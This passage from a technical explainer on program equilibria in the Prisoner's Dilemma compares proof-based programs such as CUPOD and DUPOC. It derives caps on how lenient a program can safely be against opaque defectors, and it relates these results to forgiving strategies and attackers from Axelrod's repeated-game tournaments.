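The same argument works for DUPOC if P(k) is "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". In both cases the prediction is self-fulfilling, and the programs differ only in which prediction they try to prove.

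The proof of the bounded theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows how a finite argument can replace the endless chain. For two CUPODs, it goes roughly like this:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that says "if Ψ has a short proof, the two CUPODs defect". "Short" here means below a limit that is much smaller than *k* but grows faster than the number of digits in *k*.
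2. Suppose Ψ has a short proof. The system can check that proof, which gives a longer proof of the fact that Ψ has a short proof. Combining this with Ψ proves that the two CUPODs defect, and for large *k* everything still fits within the budget.
3. The CUPODs would find this proof and defect. So if Ψ has a short proof, the two CUPODs defect. That is what Ψ says, so this reasoning proves Ψ.
4. Apart from the digits of *k*, the proof of Ψ has the same length for every *k*. Once *k* is large enough, it counts as short. Ψ therefore has a short proof, and the CUPODs defect.

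Step 2 depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system checks it. Critch and colleagues assume that the length grows by a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the proof in question is so short. Proving the bound takes up 96,000 of their roughly 159,000 lines of Lean.

Nobody has worked out how large *k* has to be. Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists for their system but don't calculate it, and Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. Levine suggests starting with an experiment that runs a bounded proof search in a weak system and records the smallest *k* at which two given programs cooperate.

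Giving CUPOD a larger budget raises its payoff against the one-line defector from 0 to 1 once the proof of defection fits, but lowers its payoff against its own copy from 3 to 1 once *k* passes the Löb threshold. There is probably a range in between where CUPOD can prove that simple defectors defect and still cooperates with itself, since the self-referential proof is much more complicated. But a designer can't aim for that range without knowing where it ends.

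A real prover may miss the self-referential proof even when the budget allows it, so two real CUPODs might cooperate for years. Whether they do would depend on the prover's search order. Critch and colleagues point out that if the search tries the self-referential proof first, two DUPOCs finish in a tiny fraction of a second. With that search order, two CUPODs would defect just as quickly, so a better prover could end their cooperation even if the rest of their code stayed the same.

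Adding randomness does not solve this. Critch and colleagues also study a DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with at least some probability, say 90 percent, and if it finds one, cooperates with that probability itself. When two of these programs meet, each cooperates at least 80 percent of the time, again by the bounded theorem. A CUPOD modified in the same way would instead usually defect against its copy.

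Critch and colleagues expect something similar to happen between institutions. Two organizations may cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a defection. If they then reveal their internal workings, each may become confident that the other will defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to become more transparent to consider adopting DUPOC-like policies first.

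### CUPOD against eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when each of eight programs plays every other program and a copy of itself, with the same large *k* for all the proof searchers. The table gives CUPOD's results and compares its payoffs with DUPOC's, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Opponent | How the opponent chooses | Outcome against CUPOD | CUPOD's payoff | DUPOC's payoff |
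|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot | Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot | Both cooperate | 3 | 5 (or 3) |
| OBot | Cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
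| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise usually copies what it does against CooperateBot | Both cooperate | 3 | 5 (or 3) |
| DUPOC | Defects unless it proves cooperation | CUPOD cooperates, DUPOC defects | 0 | 3 |
| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it proves defection | Both defect | 1 | 5 |
| **Average** | | | **1.9** | **3.25 (or 2.75)** |

The values in brackets apply if DUPOC can prove within its budget that a search of the same size fails, which is an open question. DBot and EBot both cooperate with DUPOC, but only because DUPOC's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates finds none. If DUPOC can't prove that this search fails, it defects on both of them, again by accident.

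None of the eight programs is an opaque defector, so deliberately unreadable code does not explain CUPOD's low average. CUPOD catches DefectBot and OBot, and cooperates with four of the others. It falls behind because DUPOC exploits it and because it defects against its own copy, while DUPOC cooperates with its own.

An average over eight programs depends heavily on which eight they are, so Duclaux and colleagues also looked for program equilibria, allowing each player to choose at random among the eight, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found 21 extreme equilibria, from which one can build all the others, and CUPOD appears in none of them. Removing CUPOD from the library still leaves 21.

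DUPOC is the only program that appears in every equilibrium with full cooperation. In each of these equilibria, both players choose it with a probability of at least 1/9.

One of the corner cases shows where the 1/9 comes from. Suppose a player picks CooperateBot with probability 2/3, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and DUPOC with probability 1/9. These three programs all cooperate with each other, so an opponent who chooses among them gets 2. The opponent could try two other programs:

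- DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the other two, for an average of 3 × 2/3 = 2.
- OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DUPOC, for an average of 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/9 = 2.

Neither does better than cooperating. With any less DUPOC in the mixture, at least one of them would.

CUPOD also defects on DefectBot and OBot, so it would discourage their use just as well. But against this mixture it gets only 2 × 8/9 − 1 × 1/9 = 5/3, because DUPOC exploits it. Replacing DUPOC with CUPOD in the mixture wouldn't help either. CUPOD would then get 0 against a copy of itself, and CooperateBot would be the better choice because it gets 2 against every program in the new mixture.

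The same pattern appeared when Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which successful programs become more common. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every population, with a final share between 15 and 100 percent, while CUPOD's share always fell below one in a million. When they reran the simulations assuming that DUPOC can prove the failed searches, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting at the end.

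### Testing a proof-based lenient program

A tester should use the prover and the budget that the program will have in practice, except where a test varies them.

1. **Play the one-line defector at increasing budgets.** The smallest budget at which the lenient program defects is the minimum for any use, because below it even the simplest defector gets 5.
2. **Pad the one-line defector.** Add comments, then code that never runs, up to the maximum length the rules allow. If the lenient program starts to cooperate, cap the length of submitted programs or let the budget grow with it.
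3. **Play `counter` with N at 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000.** The program should defect every time. If it cooperates at the larger values, the prover is following the loop step by step instead of finding the pattern.
4. **Play `worker`, doubling N each time.** Note the N at which the program starts to cooperate, and how long it takes simply to run that many steps. If this is well within the time limit, a simulation before the proof search will catch many defectors that the search misses.
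5. **Swap the return statements in `worker` and repeat.** The program should now cooperate at every N. A single defection means that the prover has "proved" something false, so the guarantee that the program never exploits anyone no longer holds.
6. **Play `proof_dodger_k` and DUPOC, both with the lenient program's own prover and budget.** Expect a payoff of 0 against `proof_dodger_k`, and against DUPOC too if the program is a plain CUPOD. Raising both budgets together will not change this. Only a different default, or a different kind of inspection, can.
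7. **Play a copy of the program at several budgets.** Then repeat the test with the self-referential proof of defection as the first candidate the prover tries. If the copies cooperate without this hint and defect with it, they are cooperating only because the prover has not found the proof, and the tester should repeat the test after every upgrade to the prover.

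## Calculating what the exploit is worth and how much leniency is safe

If its leniency rate *q* is between 0 and 1, a lenient program chooses at random after an inconclusive inspection:

```
def lenient_q(other):
    verdict = inspect(other, lenient_q)
    if verdict == "cooperates":
        return COOPERATE
    if verdict == "defects":
        return DEFECT
    if random() < q:          # the inspection was inconclusive
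        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

A lower *q* makes the exploit less profitable, and below a certain value it pays less than honest cooperation.

### What an opaque defector earns

An opaque defector gets T if the lenient program cooperates and P if it defects, so its expected payoff is

qT + (1 − q)P.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the exploiter's expected payoff is 1 + 4q. The lenient program's expected payoff is qS + (1 − q)P, or 1 − q.

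| Leniency rate *q* | Opaque defector | Lenient program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |

At *q* = 1, the opaque defector gets 5, compared with 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting openly. The lenient program gets 0, but a strict one would get 1.

Raising *q* by 0.1 lowers the lenient program's score by only 0.1 points per meeting but raises the defector's by 0.4. A designer who looks only at the lenient program's losses will underestimate how attractive the exploit is.

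### The cap on leniency

Suppose a player can write either a cooperator that the lenient program recognizes or an opaque defector. The cooperator gets R, so switching to the defector does not pay as long as qT + (1 − q)P is at most R. Solving for *q* gives the cap:

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Here that equals (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. Repeated-game theory has a matching formula for generous tit for tat, a strategy that forgives some defections.

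When *q* is exactly 1/2, the player is indifferent between opaque defection and cooperation, so a designer should keep *q* below 1/2. If tests measure *q* to within five percentage points, the measured value should be 0.45 or less. At a true rate of 0.45, the opaque defector's expected payoff is 2.8, which is 0.2 less than it would get by cooperating.

The cap depends on the opponent's payoffs, which the designer may not know exactly. If the opponent actually gets 6 from a successful exploit, the cap falls to 0.4, and a program with *q* = 0.45 is no longer safe.

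S affects how much the lenient program loses, but not the cap. If S were −10 instead of 0, the cap would still be 1/2, but at that rate the lenient program would lose 5.5 points in each meeting with an opaque defector. A designer who must keep this loss to at most L points therefore has a second limit, q ≤ L/(P − S), which is 1/11 when S = −10 and L = 1.

### Players the cap does not deter

The cap removes the incentive to switch from cooperation to opaque defection. But someone who was going to defect anyway would otherwise get P, not R, so they gain q(T − P) from making their code opaque, which is positive at any *q* above zero. At *q* = 1/2, opacity raises the defector's payoff from 1 to 3, and the lenient program loses q(P − S), or half a point, in each such meeting.

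Some players will defect anyway because they want to beat their opponent and don't care about their own total. Mutual cooperation gives them no lead, while opaque defection gives them an average lead of q(T − S), or 5q, so no positive leniency rate deters them.

The cap also fails if the player's honest program would be just as hard to read. An unreadable cooperator gets *q*R + (1 − *q*)S, or 3*q*, while an unreadable defector gets 1 + 4*q*. The lenient program treats the two the same way, so defecting is better at every *q*, as it would be in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma where neither program could read the other.

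Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player submits and any action they prefer, another program takes that action but looks the same to the opponent. If both players have such deviations, programs that do not randomize can sustain only the pure-strategy equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

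Most cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose the lenient program recognizes a player's honest cooperator with probability *g*, and its inspection is otherwise inconclusive. If an opaque defector is never caught, the cap with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 becomes

q ≤ (3g − 1)/(3g + 1).

This is 1/2 when the inspector always recognizes the cooperator, about 0.46 when it does so 90 percent of the time, and 0.2 when it does so half the time. It reaches zero at *g* = 1/3, and below that even a strict program gives the player no reason to cooperate. Better recognition of cooperators therefore makes more leniency safe, even if the inspector gets no better at catching defectors.

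### When some inspections succeed or opaque code has a cost

An attempt to defeat inspection may fail. If the inspector catches the defector with probability *h*, the lenient program cooperates with it only when the inspection is inconclusive and the random draw is favorable, which happens with probability (1 − h)q. The condition becomes

(1 − h)q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Opaque code may also cost something to write or run. If the cost is *c* points per game, the player subtracts it whether or not the exploit works, and the condition becomes

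(1 − h)q ≤ (R − P + c)/(T − P).

The table gives the highest safe leniency rate for a few values, rounded down.

| Chance of catching the defector (*h*) | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An inspector that catches at least half of all attempts can therefore safely be fully lenient. But *h* has to be the catch rate against the best opaque code an opponent can write, because an inspector that catches 90 percent of the defectors in a test set may catch none of those written to defeat it.

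Variation in running time is one realistic reason an exploit might fail. Only a program that takes between 9.5 and 10 seconds can exploit the lenient simulator with a ten-second limit and half a second of overhead. Suppose a defector aims for the middle of that range, but because the machine's speed varies, it lands in the range 70 percent of the time, finishes early and gets caught 15 percent of the time, and exceeds the limit 15 percent of the time. If exceeding the limit scores zero, the defector's expected payoff against a fully lenient program is 0.7 × 5 + 0.15 × 1 = 3.65, so the exploit is still worthwhile. If it lands in the range only half the time, with misses still split evenly, it gets 2.75 and would do better to cooperate.

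The cost *c* is usually small. Preparing `worker` takes about ten seconds, and its author can reuse it in every game. Even if writing it cost 100 points, that would be only 0.1 points per game over 1,000 games, which would raise the cap from 0.5 to 0.525. Because *c* is the extra cost compared with readable code, it is negative if readable code costs more. If making a cooperator readable costs one point more per game than making a defector opaque, the cap falls to 0.25.

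A cost does help against people who would defect anyway. They gain from opacity only if (1 − h)q(T − P) is greater than the cost *c*, so with *c* = 0.2 and *h* = 0, they gain nothing at a leniency rate of 0.05.

Inspection can also be costly for the inspector. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot that acts for Bob. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn in advance which it will do, and she can refuse the loan.

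Alice can't stick to paying for inspection every time. If she did, Bob would always send an honest robot, so she would be tempted to save the $2,000 and trust it blindly, which would tempt Bob to send a robot that defects. In equilibrium, both choose at random. Blind trust affects Bob the same way leniency does, so Alice trusts blindly as often as the cap allows, which is (20 − 0)/(100 − 0), or one time in five. Bob sends a defecting robot 2 percent of the time, which makes Alice's expected loss from blind trust equal to the $2,000 cost of inspection. Some defection therefore remains when leniency is exactly at the cap.

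A program can avoid Alice's temptation if its source code makes it inspect every opponent, because opponents can read the code and see that it will. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that Bob may have some influence over how hard the robot is to inspect. He can make it easier to understand if he wants Alice's trust, or obfuscate it if his interests are opposed to hers.

### Applying the formula to the ε-grounded FairBot

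A defector can also exploit the ε-grounded FairBot, because it cooperates unconditionally with probability ε. If its simulation always finishes, the defector gets

εT + (1 − ε)P,

which is 1.2 at ε = 0.05. The FairBot gets 0.95. Making the code harder to read does not increase the defector's payoff, because the FairBot only has to run it.

The cap of 1/2 also applies to ε against an opponent that always defects. The limit is lower if the opponent can defect at random, because it may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. If it defects with probability x, its expected payoff is 3 + (3ε − 1)x − (1 − ε)x². When ε is above 1/3, a small amount of random defection raises that payoff above 3, so ε should be no higher than 1/3. With T = 4, as in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, the limit is 2/3.

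In practice ε can be far smaller, but two FairBots then take longer to finish. Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the defector's payoff from 1.2 to 1.04 but raises the average number of nested simulations from 19 to 99.

On AXRP, Oesterheld described measuring a strategy's exploitability by how much an opponent can outscore it. For this FairBot it is ε(T − S), or 0.25 at ε = 0.05. Oesterheld's construction turns strategies for repeated games into programs, and each program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy it came from.

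This bound no longer holds if the FairBot has a time limit and always cooperates when a simulation runs out of time. A slow defector then gets 5 however small ε is. If the FairBot instead cooperates after a timeout with probability *q*, its total chance of cooperating with the slow defector is ε + (1 − ε)*q*. The limit of 1/3 applies to that total, because an opponent can choose at random between slow defection and quick cooperation. At ε = 0.05, *q* can be at most just under 0.3. For a lenient simulator with no unconditional cooperation, opponents that randomize this way lower the cap on *q* from 1/2 to 1/3.

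Unconditional cooperation can also make programs defect when they would otherwise cooperate. PrudentBot, for example, is a proof-searching program designed to defect against unconditional cooperators. The version in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. A FairBot with ε = 0.05 defects against an unconditional defector 95 percent of the time. If θ is 0.9, both programs cooperate and get 3. If θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects, and the FairBot gets 0.95.

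### How the cap changes with the payoffs

With the payoffs from Duclaux and colleagues' experiments (T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1), an opaque defector gets 3q, and the cap on q is (2 − 0)/(3 − 0), or 2/3. The lenient program gets −q, while a strict one would get 0.

Payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 give the same cap as payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each payoff is 1 lower, and shifting every payoff by the same amount doesn't change anyone's incentives. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the cap either.

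In both versions, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point to give the other player 3. In any game of this kind, the cap is 1 − c/b, where c is what the cooperating player gives up and b is what the other player gains.

| Cost of cooperating | Benefit to the other player | Highest safe *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 10 | 9/10 |

More leniency is safe when cooperation creates a large benefit and the cooperator gives up little, because a defector then gains relatively little by keeping what a cooperator would give up.

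### Keeping the random draw out of the opponent's reach

All these formulas assume that the opponent can't predict or influence the random draw. An opponent that can predict it can run `worker` and defect when the draw will be lenient, and cooperate in a readable way when it will not. It then gets 5 with probability *q* and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 + 2*q*. For any positive *q*, this is more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. A program that always defects gains nothing from a prediction, since it would defect either way.

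The timing of the random draw therefore matters. A designer might flip a coin before submission to choose between a fully lenient program and a strict one. The opponent's author cannot see the result, but the opponent's program can read the submitted code and respond accordingly.

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks at random among three robots, one for each move, anyone who analyzes the chosen robot learns its move. If he sends one robot that picks its move with a random number generator, they may learn only that each move has probability 1/3. A lenient program should likewise randomize during the game, using random numbers that the opponent cannot see.

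A draw from the clock or a fixed seed does not meet this condition if the opponent can work out the same number, and neither does a draw from shared random numbers. In one of the settings that Cooper and colleagues study, each program receives both a shared random sequence and a private one, and a leniency draw should come from the private sequence. But when their programs simulate another program that uses its private numbers, they receive a special symbol in place of its action, and their designer can have them punish that program.

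The opponent might also be able to change the draw. Suppose a designer has no random number generator and uses a hash of the opponent's source code instead. The opponent's author can then add a comment and keep changing it until the hash gives "cooperate". At *q* = 0.05 this takes 20 attempts on average, and 100 attempts succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The defector then gets 5 in every game.

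*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* avoids this by representing randomness as a string of random bits that each program receives as a separate input. A program that cooperates only when the first *n* bits are all zero does so with probability 1/2ⁿ, so two bits give a leniency rate of 1/4. Three bits have eight possible values, so cooperating on three of them gives a rate of 0.375.

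To test the draw, a designer can write several opaque defectors that differ only in a comment and play each one many times. If the lenient program always cooperates with some versions and always defects against others, its choice depends on the opponent's code, so an opponent can control it.

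## Comparing the exploit with attacks on forgiving repeated-game strategies

The same exploit has an older version in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players meet for many rounds and see each other's past moves. Some strategies forgive a defection in case it was a mistake, so an attacker can profit by defecting in a pattern that these strategies always forgive. Game theorists have derived two limits on how much a strategy can safely forgive, and one of them is the same as the cap on *q*.

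### Why noise makes forgiveness useful

Two players who use tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move, cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake.

Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. In the next round, the other retaliates, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. The first player then retaliates for the retaliation. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this as a deadlock in which the players take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. A second accident can end the alternation, but it is as likely to start mutual defection as to restore cooperation.

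Game theorists call such accidents noise, and usually model them as a small probability that a player makes the opposite move from the one its strategy chose. Over a long noisy game, two tit for tat players spend a quarter of the rounds in each cell of the payoff table. Their average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if they chose their moves by flipping coins. If mistakes are rarer, the players just take longer to reach this average. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that any amount of noise sharply reduces tit for tat's performance. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s*, confirmed the comparison with a random player by simulation.

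Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with some probability *f* after the other player defects. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) places it in a family of strategies defined by two probabilities, that of cooperating after a cooperation and that of cooperating after a defection. Always cooperating is (1, 1), tit for tat is (1, 0) and generous tit for tat is (1, *f*). *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) credits the generous version to a 1992 paper by Nowak and Sigmund.

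Even a modest *f* raises scores considerably. At *f* = 1/3, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before one player forgives. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, two generous players average about 2.97 points per round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

Tit for two tats instead forgives by a fixed rule. It defects only if the other player defected in both of the previous two rounds, so a single accidental defection never causes retaliation.

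### How alternation beats tit for two tats

Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row. An attacker who knows this rule can defect in every other round, and the strategy will cooperate throughout.

| Round | Attacker | Tit for two tats | Attacker's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
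| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |

The attacker averages 4 points per round and the victim 1.5. Greedier patterns do worse. If the attacker defects twice and then cooperates once, tit for two tats retaliates in every third round, and the attacker's payoffs of 5, 5 and 0 average 3.33.

Requiring more evidence before retaliating makes the problem worse. Against a strategy that waits for *n* defections in a row before retaliating, an attacker can defect in *n* − 1 of every *n* rounds. The attacker averages 5 − 2/*n* points per round and the victim 3/*n*. "Tit for three tats" would therefore get only 1 point per round, the same as under mutual defection.

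Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked out which strategies of this kind are safe. They studied players who remember the opponent's last two moves, mostly in the donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. In that game, a strategy that always rewards cooperation is safe if it withstands two attackers, one who always defects and one who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Tit for two tats withstands the constant defector but fails against the alternator, however large *b* is compared with *c*, so testing it only against constant defection would miss the weakness.

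### TESTER and TRANQUILIZER

Two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 showed both the appeal and the weakness of tit for two tats. The first had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random, and each pair played 200 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit for tat won with an average of 504 points per game, according to the score table in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015). Full cooperation would have given each player 600 points.

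Nobody entered tit for two tats in Axelrod's first tournament, although he had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program. He later calculated that it would have won (Hofstadter, 1983, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*). He sent this analysis to everyone who entered the second tournament, which had 62 entries plus the random program. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit for two tats, which came 24th, and tit for tat won again.

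Some of the other entrants had prepared for forgiving opponents. David Gladstein's TESTER defects in the first round to test the other player's response. If the other player ever defects, TESTER cooperates and then plays tit for tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperates in rounds two and three and then defects every other round. It never defects twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliates. In a game of 151 rounds, the average length in the second tournament, TESTER gets 603 points and tit for two tats gets 228. If both had cooperated throughout, each would have gotten 453.

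Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER builds up a longer record of cooperation before it defects and measures the response. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, part of an open-source library of repeated-game strategies, reconstructs the rule from the original program. After the opening rounds, TRANQUILIZER defects with a probability of about 5 percent while its average score is at least 2.25 points per round, and it always cooperates in the round after such a defection. If the opponent keeps cooperating, the probability gradually rises toward 25 percent. Because TRANQUILIZER cooperates after each of these defections, it ends up defecting in about one round in five. Against tit for two tats it then averages 3.4 points per round, and its opponent averages 2.4.

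Neither attacker did well overall. TRANQUILIZER came 27th and TESTER 46th, because a probe that gains points against one opponent can lose many against another. When TESTER meets tit for tat, it gets 5 and then 0 in the first two rounds, and the two cooperate from then on, so TESTER scores one point less than if it had always cooperated. But another entry in the tournament never forgave a defection, and against such an opponent TESTER's opening move leads to mutual defection for the rest of the game. Compared with cooperating, TESTER gains about 1 point per round against tit for two tats and loses about 2 against an unforgiving player. To break even, it needs to meet tit for two tats about twice as often as unforgiving players.

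### Checking the tournament against the surviving code

The original ranking came from five games per pair, so luck could have affected it. The final tournament code is lost, but a Fortran program containing all 63 rules survives. *TourExec-Doc* (Axelrod, 1996) describes the small edits needed to run it on a later compiler. Knight and colleagues got the program running again and played the whole tournament 25,000 times.

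Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the reruns, and most rules finished within three places of their original rank. TESTER was one of the two biggest exceptions, rising from 46th to 36th. Exploiting forgiving players therefore worked somewhat better than the published ranking suggested, though still not well. TRANQUILIZER and tit for two tats each moved by fewer than ten places.

The code also confirms how TESTER plays. Axelrod-Python has one version based on Axelrod's description and another reconstructed from the Fortran. The reconstructed version defects whenever it has cooperated in more than half of the rounds so far. Against a player who always cooperates, both versions defect once, cooperate twice, and then alternate, starting with a defection.

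Axelrod found a formula that predicted almost all of the variation in rules' overall scores from their results against just five opponents, including TESTER and TRANQUILIZER. The formula also explained about 96 percent of the variation in the reruns. A designer can therefore learn a lot about how a strategy will do, at least against a similar set of opponents, by testing it against a few well-chosen attackers.

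A strategy's results can vary widely depending on its opponents. In a 19-strategy tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran in 2012, generous tit for tat came second by average score and tit for two tats came third, according to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*. The format also matters. When Rapoport and colleagues divided the entries from Axelrod's first tournament into three groups in every possible way and had the group winners play a final, tit for tat won only 11 percent of these tournaments.

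The evidence that forgiveness helps in noisy tournaments is also mixed. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a noisy tournament in which tit for tat did poorly and strategies that cooperated more than their partners scored well. But when Knight and colleagues added 1 percent noise to Axelrod's second tournament, tit for tat fell from 1st to 28th and tit for two tats from 24th to 38th. The winner cooperated slightly less than average. Knight and colleagues caution that the entrants had not designed their rules for noise. Still, whether forgiveness helps evidently depends on how many opponents take advantage of it, as well as on whether mistakes happen.

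### The largest safe generosity

For generous tit for tat, the overview in Axelrod-Python sets *f* at the smaller of two values:

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

Each comes from a different attack.

An attacker can defect once against generous tit for tat and then go back to cooperating. The defection gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round, generous tit for tat retaliates with probability 1 − *f*, which gives the attacker S instead of R. The expected loss is therefore (1 − *f*)(R − S), or 3(1 − *f*) points. The attacker gains nothing on average if this loss is at least 2, so *f* must be at most 1/3 to prevent a gain. Alternating between defection and cooperation repeats this attack, so the same limit applies.

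A constant defector gives the forgiving player the same evidence every round, so each round after the first is like a separate meeting between an opaque defector and a lenient program. The cap on *f* is therefore the same as the cap on *q*, (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2.

| Forgiveness *f* | Alternating attacker | Constant defector | Cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3 |
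| 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 3.25 | 3 | 3 |

The safe maximum is therefore 1/3. At *f* = 0.4, constant defection still doesn't pay, but alternation does.

The same reasoning can repair tit for two tats. Suppose the strategy always retaliates after two defections in a row, but remembers an isolated defection for two rounds and forgives it with probability *f* in each. The most tempting attack is to defect in every third round, which gives an expected 5 + 3*f* + 3*f* over three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating, so any *f* up to 2/3 is safe. This is twice the limit for generous tit for tat because the strategy has two chances to retaliate for each defection.

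The limit on constant defection has a counterpart when an opaque defector meets a lenient program, but the limit on single defections does not. The limit on single defections depends on the attacker getting S by cooperating while the victim retaliates, which takes a second round. In a one-shot game, the lenient program responds in the same round as the defection, so an unlucky defector gets P instead of S.

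A simulation can take the place of the earlier round, though. An opponent that defects at random against the ε-grounded FairBot may defect in the simulation and cooperate in the real game. It then gets S, as the alternating attacker does, so the safe limit on ε is also 1/3. A designer whose program copies a simulation's result should therefore use the lower of the two limits.

Both limits are 1 − *c*/*b* in the donation game. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, explain why timing does not matter there. In an additive game, each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own move and another that depends on the other player's. Total payoffs then depend only on how often each player cooperates. For a strategy that depends only on the opponent's previous move, it is therefore enough to check opponents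 who always make the same move.

Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are not additive, because defecting gains 2 points if the other player cooperates but only 1 if they defect. An attacker therefore does better by defecting when the other player is going to cooperate. Alternation does this, which is why it sets the lower limit. If S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, were −3 rather than 0, defecting would gain 4 points against a defector, and constant defection would set the limit instead.

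### What carries over to program games

Alternation and opaque defection both work because the victim needs a fixed amount of evidence before it retaliates. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so the attacker cooperates after each defection. A lenient simulator retaliates only if its simulation finishes within 9.5 seconds, so `worker` takes 9.8 seconds. Changing the threshold does not help in either case, because an attacker who can read the new rule can adjust to it.

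Forgiving at random makes a strategy harder to exploit. Tit for two tats always lets an isolated defection pass, so the attacker can take the 2 extra points without risk, whereas generous tit for tat makes every defection risky. A leniency rate below the cap protects a lenient program in the same way, provided that the opponent can't predict the random draw. An attacker who could predict generous tit for tat's draws would defect whenever the strategy was about to forgive.

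Generous tit for tat's forgiveness probability of 1/3 is stricter than necessary if the only threat is an opaque defector, for which the limit is 1/2. A designer who copies the leniency of tit for two tats because it did well in some tournaments will be far too lenient, since those results depended on how many of the opponents were attackers.

Probing is a bigger threat in program games than it was in Axelrod's tournaments. TESTER has to defect to find out whether its opponent is forgiving, and the opponent sees the defection. Someone writing an opaque defector can privately run a lenient program against hundreds of test programs, or read its leniency rate in the source code. The opaque defector can also read each opponent's code during the game and defect only against the lenient ones. TESTER lost points when it probed unforgiving opponents, but an attacker who can identify strict programs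 in advance avoids this loss.

### What the victim of a one-shot exploit cannot do

In a repeated game, the victim sees each defection while there is still time to respond, so it can start out lenient and become stricter if it is exploited. Rob Cave's entry, which came fourth in the second tournament, does this. It forgives half of all defections at first, more than the safe limit of 1/3, but once the opponent has defected 18 times, it retaliates for every further defection. It also defects if the opponent's overall share of defections gets too high.

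An isolated defection against this rule gains an average of half a point while forgiveness is still possible. Only the first 17 defections can be forgiven, so an attacker who spaces them out gains about 8.5 points in total. That is less than 2 percent of the 453 points that full cooperation earns in a game of average length. A lenient program in a one-shot game can't limit its losses this way, because it can detect a defection only after the game is over.

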